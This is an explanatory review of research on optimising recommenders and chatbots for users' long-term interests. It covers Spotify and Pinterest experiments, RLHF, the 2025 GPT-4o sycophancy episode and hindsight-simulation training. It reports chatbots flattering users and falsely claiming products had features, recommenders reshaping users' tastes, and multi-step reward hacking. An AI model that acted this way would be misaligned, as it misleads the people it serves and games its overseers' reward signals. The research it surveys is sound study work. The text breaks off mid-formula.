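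In that experiment, Spotify promoted podcasts at the top of its home screen for a week in 12 markets and followed listeners for 60 days. Editors had chosen between 3 and 74 of Spotify's own exclusive podcasts for each market. All the methods tested picked the same podcast for about 37 per cent of users. Among the rest, fewer people tried the podcast when Spotify used the long-term score than when it maximised the chance of a first listen. But the long-term group spent 81 per cent more minutes on the recommended podcast over the 60 days and listened on 32 per cent more days.

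A larger test changed a row of podcast recommendations on the home screen for nine weeks, with tens of thousands of podcasts to choose from. The effects were much smaller because the researchers measured people's podcast listening across the whole app:

| Outcome | Change with the long-term score |
|---|---|
| All podcast minutes in the eighth week | +1.7% |
| Minutes spent on podcasts discovered in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
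| Users who made at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

A discovery counted as lasting if the person listened to the podcast on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The 1.7 per cent is a better estimate of how much the change increased podcast listening because it allows for time people took from other podcasts, though it would still miss time they took from music. The increase in weekly listening built up over many weeks, so an ordinary two-week test would probably have underestimated it.

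Maystre and colleagues also developed a score for podcasts that people already know. It subtracts the listening that would have happened without a recommendation, so a reminder scores low for someone who already plays the show every morning. They examined this score using past records but had not shown it worked in a live test.

### Learning before the sixty days are over

Spotify's system still had to wait 60 days to learn how well a new podcast kept its listeners. Until then, it gave every recent release the same default value. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use each day of listening data as it arrives.

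The method starts with a model of the delayed reward. For every listener who discovers a podcast, Spotify records a 1 for each day she listens and a 0 for each day she doesn't. The reward is the total over 60 days. The researchers used older podcasts to learn what usually happens on each day and how the days are related, such as how strongly a podcast's return rate on the fifth day predicts its return rate on the fiftieth. This gives them a prior, which is a range of plausible results for a new podcast before anybody has heard it.

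The model then updates this range every day. Someone who discovered the podcast ten days ago contributes ten days of data, and someone who found it yesterday contributes one. This is a Bayesian update, which combines the prior with new evidence according to how reliable each is. With a single early measure, it takes this form:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (early result − expected early result)

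The number k is larger when the early result predicts the final reward well and when many people have tried the podcast. Suppose that new podcasts average three listening days per listener, with a standard deviation of 1 between podcasts. A podcast's true first-week score has a correlation of 0.8 with its 60-day average, and one new podcast's measured score is 1.5 standard deviations above normal. With invented figures for the variation among listeners, the update gives:

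| Listeners so far | k | New estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 3.6 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 4.2 | 0.61 |

More listeners make the first-week score more accurate, but they can't remove all the uncertainty, because some podcasts start well and then lose their audience.

The program chooses podcasts by Thompson sampling, which takes this remaining uncertainty into account. It draws one random value from each podcast's range of plausible rewards and recommends the podcast with the highest draw. For example, if an established podcast has an estimate of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the new podcast with 100 listeners, estimated at 3.6, would still win about 32 per cent of the draws because its estimate is less certain. If its standard deviation were also 0.2, it would win about 8 per cent. The program therefore tries uncertain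 podcasts more often and stops once it has good evidence that they are worse.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others in simulations that drew on 8.77 million records of how people listened to podcasts after discovering them. They measured each method's regret, which is the reward it lost by not always recommending the best podcast:

| Method | What it learns from | Result with 200 podcasts |
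|---|---|---|
| Day-two proxy | Whether people listen again the next day | Kept losing reward throughout |
| Waiting | The complete 60-day total | About as poor as the proxy until day 60, then improved |
| Impatient bandit | Every day of listening so far | Only slightly worse than the ideal |
| Ideal | All 60 days immediately, which is impossible in practice | Best |

Waiting for full results worked less well when the catalogue kept changing. In a simulation with 60 podcasts at a time, the researchers replaced the oldest one every day, so the program received a podcast's full results only when it was about to be replaced. Waiting then did no better than using the day-two proxy, and the impatient bandit lost less than half as much reward as either method.

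When the researchers replaced the prior with one that contained no information from older podcasts, the impatient bandit did about as badly as waiting. Early data are useful only if the program already has information about what they usually lead to, so the method, like the surrogate index, depends on new cases resembling old ones.

To measure how informative early feedback is, the researchers define the "Value of Progressive Feedback". It is the amount by which partial results reduce uncertainty about an option's true average reward, beyond what complete results already show. With the normal distributions that their model assumes, this is:

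value = ½ × ln(variance without partial results / variance with them)

For the podcast with 10,000 early listeners, the variance falls from 1 to about 0.37, which gives a value of 0.50. The researchers prove an upper limit on the average regret and show that early feedback multiplies this limit by e^(−value). Here the factor is 0.61, so the limit falls by about 39 per cent. If early results contained no information, the value would be zero and the limit wouldn't change. In simulations with artificial data, the actual reduction in regret followed a similar pattern.

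A company can estimate this number from past records before it builds a new system. The retailer could use it to check whether two weeks of returns are enough to predict a lamp's ninety-day result.

Spotify then tested the predictive model in a two-month experiment on its row of podcast recommendations. The control group received recommendations from the earlier system, which waited 60 days for evidence on each podcast. Both groups saw nearly the same number of recommendations:

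| Outcome per recommendation shown | Recent releases | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% higher | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% higher | 7% higher |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% higher | Over 10% higher |

The gains for recent releases are large partly because the old system had no information about how often people would return to each one. The measures count only listening that followed directly from a recommendation, so they could include time that people would otherwise have spent on another podcast.

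The live test supports the predictive model but not the whole bandit method. Spotify ranked podcasts by their estimated rewards and left out the random draws, because exploration was not a priority for the teams running the test. The test also had no group whose system used only an early proxy. The evidence that the full method beats an early proxy therefore comes from simulations, although Maystre and colleagues had already found that using Spotify's 60-day score worked better than maximising first listens.

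### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, a service where people browse and save images known as Pins, avoids most of the delay by looking only a short way ahead. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system that credits a recommended Pin with useful actions that the person takes later in the same session:

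reward = w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the value of the next action, w₂ the value of the one after it, and so on. If someone opens a picture of a kitchen, saves the second related Pin and downloads the fifth, and the save and the download are each worth 1, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the picture a reward of 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56. The sum stops at the end of the session, so the reward covers minutes of activity. Whether it is connected with long-term use depends on which actions the company counts.

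To choose them, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting increase in use. They studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and used a model to predict which would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4 per cent reached that level. Given one person who reached it and one who did not, the model ranked them correctly about 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

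People who clicked on more Pins were more likely to become regular users. But once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen and for their usual behaviour, a higher click rate predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Saving Pins, exploring related ones and engaging deeply with several topics still predicted a higher chance. Sessions that included these actions tended to last longer, and people returned sooner after longer sessions.

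These are correlations, and someone planning a new kitchen might save more Pins, browse for longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends. The downstream reward has the same weakness, because it credits a Pin with later saves that might have happened anyway. Pinterest therefore needed live tests to find out whether rewarding these actions changed what people did.

It tested three additions to the ranking of its home feed, each on 1.5 per cent of traffic for three to four weeks. A "successful" session contained at least one action such as a search, a save or opening a Pin:

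| Addition | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for Pins that people open and quickly abandon | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Reward for engaging with a new kind of interest | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The reward for later downloads and screenshots also increased the number of weekly users by about 0.1 per cent. Pinterest later added rewards for deeper sessions to other parts of the service, where successful sessions rose by 0.15 per cent for related Pins and 0.14 per cent for notifications.

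The first version of the penalty applied when somebody closed a Pin within one second and took no valuable action afterwards. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement worsened among less regular users. The change also drew activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The researchers found that less regular users often took useful actions after opening a Pin for only slightly more than half a second, so they shortened the limit to half a second for this group. In a month-long test of the new version, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both regular and less regular users, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

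These experiments give good evidence that a downstream reward can increase activity over a few weeks. They give weaker evidence about retention over a year, because the offline study had a horizon of only two weeks and the live tests lasted about a month.

### Whether more use means more satisfaction

The Spotify and Pinterest results all come from recorded behaviour. Returning to a podcast on ten separate days is stronger evidence of satisfaction than trying it once, because the listener already knew what it was like and could have chosen something else each time. But she may also return out of habit, which is one reason retention is a poor aim by itself.

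Spotify's measure also depends on how often a podcast releases episodes. Someone who plays every episode on its release day would listen to a daily news show on all 60 days, but to a weekly documentary on only about nine. She may value the documentary more, yet the news show would score higher. Dividing listening days by episodes released would reduce this bias, but would create another against podcasts whose listeners pick only the episodes that interest them.

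At Pinterest, saves and downloads are better evidence of satisfaction than time spent, because people usually save a picture they want to use. The fall in hidden and reported Pins suggests that the penalty removed some unwelcome recommendations. None of these measures shows whether the person later cooked the recipe or liked the kitchen.

Spotify could test the connection with satisfaction without slowing its experiments. It already follows listeners for 60 days, so at the end it could ask a random sample from each group, including people who had stopped listening, whether they were glad they had tried the recommended podcasts.

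## Language models trained on immediate approval

Spotify can check after sixty days whether a listener still plays a podcast, but a company that runs a chatbot rarely has such a record. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may act on the answer months later, and the company will probably never learn what happened. But it can easily ask her what she thinks of the answer as soon as she has read it.

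Chatbots use large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training such a model on an enormous collection of text, developers usually adjust its behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a typical version, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give every answer a score, r, that accounts for many such choices:

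chance that a person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If people prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is one point higher than B's. Further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring answers, including to questions whose answers nobody has rated.

The reward is based on immediate ratings, which people give before they know how the advice turns out. If the retailer's chatbot tells a shopper that a lamp has a dimmer when it doesn't, she may rate the answer highly and discover the mistake a week later. Unless somebody connects her complaint with that conversation, the false answer remains in the training data as a success. A higher discount factor wouldn't help, because the data contain no later reward to count.

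### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or praises people too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training. It combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

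A weighted sum with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' votes score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is the primary signal plus w times the votes, the two answers tie when w is 1. When w is 0.6, the honest answer still wins. But if another change adds a signal that favours the flattering answer by the same margin as the votes, also with a weight of 0.6, the combined weight is 1.2 and the flattering answer wins. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. At OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself.

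The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes the company had just added to the reward.

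By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In a shorter post that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to revise how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not specify a time horizon, survey question or weight. The fuller post of 2 May was mainly about release procedures. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good.

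Those procedures can stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but training may still produce one. The promise about satisfaction concerns training, and its value depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. OpenAI could ask people a month later whether the advice had helped, or it could count how many still used ChatGPT. Retention would be much easier to measure, but it could rise for reasons unrelated to good advice.

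### Rating advice with the outcome in view

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose changing what evaluators know when they rate an answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice. Real outcomes would take too long to arrive, and deliberately exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. In the researchers' shopping task, the method works as follows:

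1. The chatbot receives a table with the price and eight features of each of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can't see the full table.
2. The customer asks about the products, and the chatbot answers.
3. A language model playing the customer decides which product to buy, if any.
4. A language model acting as a simulator works out what happens next, for example whether the television she bought really has 8K resolution.
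5. An evaluator compares two such conversations, knowing their outcomes, and picks the better service.
6. Training uses these choices in the same way as ordinary RLHF.

An invented example shows why step 4 matters. If a product meets the customer's need, she gains 0.9. If it doesn't, she loses 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. No product on offer is likely to suit her, and the best has a 20 per cent chance. A chatbot that exaggerates could persuade her that the chance is 95 per cent:

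value she expects = 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.81

value in hindsight = 0.20 × 0.9 − 0.80 × 1 = −0.62

An honest chatbot would tell the customer not to buy, which scores 0 under both immediate and hindsight ratings. Immediate ratings therefore reward the exaggeration, and hindsight ratings reward the honest answer. The simulator calculates whether the product is suitable without using the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by raising her hopes.

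Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the evaluator and the simulator, so no human ratings went into this training. The researchers measured what the customer actually gained as follows:

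utility = 0, if she buys nothing

utility = −1, if the product doesn't meet her requirement

utility = lowest price of a suitable product / price she paid, if it does

A customer who pays £1,000 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs £800 has a utility of 0.8.

When the researchers trained the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. With hindsight training, both rose. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

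The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of the chatbot. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
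|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and might have released the worse one. People's immediate ratings of the worse chatbot had no significant correlation with what they gained. The correlation was significant for the chatbot trained with hindsight, presumably because its customers had accurate information when they rated it.

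These large differences come from a randomised comparison with real people, and they support the central claim that training on immediate approval can teach a chatbot to mislead. They are weaker evidence about long horizons, because participants learned the outcome in the same session. The researchers also set the participants' requirements. Both models were far smaller than those in leading chatbots, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

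The benefits of training with hindsight carried over only modestly to other tasks. On the TrustLLM tests, the average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.44 before the shopping training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The sycophancy score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.685 to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and fell from 0.685 to 0.667 after training with hindsight.

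### Dependence on the simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot's answers can't influence those mistakes. This removes a reason to deceive, but the chatbot can still learn the simulator's errors. Suppose that leaving a job to start a business is worth 10 if it succeeds and −8 if it fails, compared with 0 for staying. If the true chance of success is 30 per cent, leaving is worth −2.6 on average. If the simulator used 60 per cent instead, leaving would appear to be worth 2.8, and training would favour advice to resign, which would be bad advice even though the chatbot hadn't misled the evaluator.

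Shopping advice is easy to evaluate because anyone can check a table to see whether a television has 8K resolution. Advice about careers or marriages is harder to evaluate because there is no such table, and the outcome also depends on what the person does over several years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture complicated processes with many stages. Evaluators also see the original conversation along with the outcome, so they could still rate a charming answer too highly.

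The simulated person can be wrong too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a simulation based on a reasonable-looking description of a user may still fail to match how that user behaves. Its method uses the description to simulate a conversation, compares the result with the real one, and revises the description where they differ. This is a sensible check on the simulated customer in step 3, but it requires a record of what the real person did, which the company usually lacks for long-term advice.

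Other developers are training models against simulated users for different purposes. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) builds its simulator from Amazon reviews and Google reviews of places in New York. Reviews often describe how a purchase turned out, so they may contain some of the hindsight that immediate ratings lack. But the system simulates engagement, and accurate predictions of engagement wouldn't show that the advice helped users. Most of the direct evidence for hindsight training still comes from the original researchers' tests.

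### Being liked and being useful

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

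This is a gap between being liked and being useful if making up was the better course. The researchers had no independent judgment of who was right in the 800 conflicts, and some participants may have been. Two companion experiments found results in the same direction when participants imagined themselves in conflicts adapted from online posts whose writers other people had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers took all the measurements immediately after one exchange, so these cover participants' intentions but not their later behaviour.

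*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest gap between immediate approval and a later outcome. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one consistently rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people.

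The difference is small, and satisfaction with friends is only an indirect test of whether advice was good. In a separate experiment by the same team, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but no better for practical advice, which suggests that they did not prefer sycophancy for its information. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

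Ibrahim and colleagues also found that, after a single conversation, a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy with disapproval, so part of the effect they found may have come from the critical chatbot prompting people to reconsider, rather than from the sycophantic one making them more stubborn.

Throughout the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their conversations higher than people with the neutral one did, and their sense that it understood them grew. Collecting the same ratings for longer would therefore not have exposed the problem. This matters for OpenAI's promise, because the company described its mistake as too much attention to short-term feedback. It has to ask users about something else, such as whether the advice worked or how things are going with the people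 involved.

Counting how often people act on advice isn't a satisfactory alternative. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5 per cent of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions.

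Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who had followed their advice said it had made them feel better, but people who had followed suggestions about hobbies said so just as strongly. A company that treated followed advice as a success would have counted three-quarters of the advice conversations as successes, although on average they improved well-being no more than conversations about hobbies. The study can't show that the advice was useless, since someone might make a better career decision without feeling happier within three weeks. It also had no group without a chatbot, and it did not test whether people preferred less useful advice.

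People may also like advice without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or no one. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups.

In a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss a particular kind of topic. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers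 adjusted for participants' starting levels on these measures.

The trial didn't assign people to different amounts of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. An emotionally expressive voice raised average use to 6.16 minutes a day, from 4.35 minutes for text. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the voice itself affected how long people talked, so adjusting for time makes this comparison less reliable than one based on random assignment alone. The study also doesn't show a gap between how much people liked the chatbot and how useful it was. It does show that heavy use can accompany poor outcomes, which is a good reason not to treat heavy use as evidence of benefit.

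Some effects may appear only with repeated use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found no effect on emotional or social health after one conversation, but relatively worse emotional health after a month of emotional conversations. Participants were not randomly assigned to the short or long study, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

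Chatbots can also benefit people over time. In a randomised trial at several institutions, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that an app called Flourish supported students' emotional well-being, mainly by sustaining positive feelings. Its designers built it for that purpose, so the result fits the view that what a chatbot is designed to do matters more than whether people talk to one.

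### The alignment-myopia argument

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, turn findings like these into a general case against current training. The researchers, who work at Google, use "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on what users prefer now and too little attention to later consequences. Their argument has three premises:

- Developers rely heavily on short-term preferences, which assumes that what people like now is a reliable guide to what will benefit them.
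- People's preferences conflict and often favour immediate satisfaction.
- People now use chatbots repeatedly as tutors, colleagues and companions, so small effects can accumulate in a person and spread through a society.

They conclude that training should also account for long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. For example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A doctor might rate every answer highly during that year because each one saved her time.

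The GPT-4o episode and the hindsight experiments support the first premise. There is much less evidence for the third, especially for the claims about whole societies. Denton and colleagues say that distorted expectations from chatbots can contribute to long-term withdrawal and loneliness, citing Fang and colleagues among others. But Fang and colleagues found a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. The randomised trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no withdrawal. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one cause of the risks they describe, and that companions and tutoring systems have helped some users.

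Their criticism of retention is better supported. They recount how recommender systems moved from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value", which companies then mostly measured by retention or continued engagement. These measures often miss harms such as addiction, and optimising for them can make those harms worse. The danger is greater for a chatbot that gives personal advice, because someone who comes to depend on it will keep returning and so raise its retention. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy made people more willing to return, so rewarding return visits would probably have encouraged it.

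Denton and colleagues also concede that evidence about long-term effects rarely influences the objectives, data or tests that developers use. Diaries and panel studies are hard to run on a large scale, and a change in somebody's life over several months is hard to trace to one feature of a chatbot. The evidence also tends to arrive after development has moved on. Luettgau and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and published their results in November 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in its first year.

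### Writing long-term interests into principles

Developers can avoid some of this delay by stating in advance how a chatbot should treat its users' long-term interests. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model judges and revises answers according to written principles, and its judgements are then used to train a reward model. One principle might be that a chatbot should not endorse a decision merely to please the person making it. The model can apply this rule immediately, without a record of how similar decisions turned out. Because the rule is in ordinary language, users and critics can also dispute it.

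The judge still has to predict consequences when a principle is as broad as "serve the user's long-term interests". It may do this better than the user, since it isn't being flattered, but it has no more information about the future than she does. Hindsight training is at least meant to supply an outcome. Denton and colleagues add that methods based on principles still mostly assess isolated answers. One reassuring reply to someone who has argued with her sister may be reasonable. But she could receive a similar reply every evening for three weeks and stop raising the matter with her sister, without any single answer breaking the principle.

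The GPT-4o update also shows that other rewards can outweigh a written principle during training. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company tried to reward following the Spec, among other things. The new mix of reward signals still produced a sycophantic model, and no test required for release checked for sycophancy. A written commitment to users' long-term interests therefore needs enough weight in training and a test that the model must pass before release.

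Principles have one practical advantage over long-term ratings. A company may have replaced a model by the time it collects six-month ratings of it, but it can turn a lesson from a six-month study into a rule for later models. If other researchers confirm the result from Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, a developer could require its chatbots to offer another person's perspective when users describe a quarrel, and check whole conversations for this before every release. The developer would still be deciding what is good for people, so the earlier objection about paternalism applies to this rule as much as to any other long-term aim.

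## Whether the optimiser itself should plan over a long horizon

Developers who want a system to serve people's long-term interests must decide whether to judge an action by its results months later (long-term evaluation) and whether to train the system to choose a sequence of actions that together maximise a later score (long-horizon planning). These two choices are easy to confuse.

The retailer could evaluate picks over the long term without having the program plan ahead. An experienced buyer might score each lamp by how well she expects it to last a year, while training rewards the program for each pick separately. The program would then get no extra reward for a pick that makes its later picks score better.

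A sales chatbot can plan ahead within a conversation without any long-term evaluation. Suppose its only reward is whether the shopper buys something before she leaves, regardless of whether she keeps it, and training credits every message with that result. The chatbot may learn to spend three messages asking about her home because shoppers who talk about themselves are more likely to buy later in the conversation.

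### The argument against planning

The case for judging by long-term results but not training a system to plan for them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any long-term score that a company can compute is a proxy.
2. Users' tastes, habits and reports affect that score.
3. A system that plans ahead can raise the score by changing them.
4. A longer horizon can therefore add a reason to manipulate people.

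Suppose a news app's program chooses between balanced and angry articles (the figures are invented). An ordinary reader clicks on 50 per cent of balanced articles and 40 per cent of angry ones. Each angry article has a 5 per cent chance of turning her into a permanent fan of angry articles, who clicks on 80 per cent of them. A program that maximises the next click shows her balanced articles. One that maximises the discounted total of clicks may not:

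| Discount factor per article | Always balanced | Always angry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.24 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 73.3 |

Showing an angry article loses 0.1 clicks now and gains an expected 0.05 × 0.3 × γ/(1 − γ) clicks later, where γ is the discount factor. The loss and gain are equal when γ is about 0.87. Above that, the program changes the reader's tastes without representing anger or manipulation. It only has to estimate that certain articles lead to more clicks later.

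Earlier sections support the first premise well, though some proxies are much safer than others. A record of whether a lamp's switch broke within ninety days is close to what the retailer cares about, and the choice of emails won't change it. Evidence from real users also supports the second premise. Google's advertisements changed people's willingness to click, and people who gave up Facebook for four weeks valued it less afterwards. Those studies show changes in habits and valuations, which may be easier to shift than political views or musical taste.

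The third premise is less certain. The system's actions have to change people noticeably, its data have to record the change, and its training has to link the change to those actions. The chocolate-and-kale simulations showed how hard it is to learn such slow effects. The difficulty that stops a program from learning to build up satisfaction can also stop it from learning to reshape tastes.

Even if all three premises hold, planning can also remove a reason to harm people. A far-sighted program avoided sending the retailer's customers the pushy email because annoyed customers bought less later. But planning protects users only from harms that lower the later score, and it encourages any that raise it.

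### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, offer a more precise way to state the third premise. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve a system's score. The incentive is revealed if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. For example, a recommender can improve its click predictions by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Training it only on immediate results may hide this incentive, but the incentive is still present.

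The researchers tested whether short-sighted training reliably hides such incentives, using a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next turn. A program with a discount factor of zero should never cooperate, and programs with ordinary training almost never learned to.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best. Each program still had a discount factor of zero, but many now cooperated, partly because selection used scores from several turns and so favoured programs that had earned the delayed points. Q-learning, another common method, failed even without this selection, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous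 move, so it associated cooperating with the point it had earned by cooperating the turn before.

Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it stands for any sacrifice that improves a system's later position. A company might therefore train a short-sighted recommender but keep whichever version has the best retention each quarter, and so select for the behaviour it meant to rule out. The effect would probably be weaker than in the game, since a company makes far fewer selections than the researchers' software.

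Krueger and colleagues also built a news recommender with simulated readers. The readers became more interested in whatever it showed them, and used the service more or less depending on how much they liked its top article. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only when accuracy exceeded 60 per cent. The researchers built this drift into the simulation, so their result shows that a training method can increase drift, but not how much occurs on a real service.

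One proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates programs among several copies of the environment so that no program benefits from its own earlier moves. It worked in the game, except in some cases with few programs and frequent selection, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent. It did not work well in the news simulation.

### Changing what simulated users like

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. Their users were also simulated. Each user's tastes moved gradually towards what they expected the system to offer. The researchers made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

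The researchers scored the content users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at that moment, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers call changes in taste under random recommendations "natural" preference shifts. A negative score means the content went against the tastes used to score it.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
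|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning raised engagement by 31 per cent. A company that looked only at this figure would have counted it as a success, although users were now choosing things they would have rejected before their tastes changed. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem in this simulation without removing it.

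Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which manipulation would be advantageous, and acknowledged that not all real services have them. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their results show that the third premise can hold, but a company can't use them to determine how likely it is to hold for its own users.

A system can also exploit people's weaknesses without changing their tastes, so a test that looked only for changes in taste would miss it. In Shirali's 2025 mathematical model, users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, but the algorithm accounts for later engagement, and users who don't look far enough ahead end up serving its objective. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating what people say, even if this delays their progress.

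### Planning through an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to keep foresight while training a system on only one step at a time. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

MONA replaces the later rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning with an overseer's opinion:

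MONA reward = rᴵ + rᴬ

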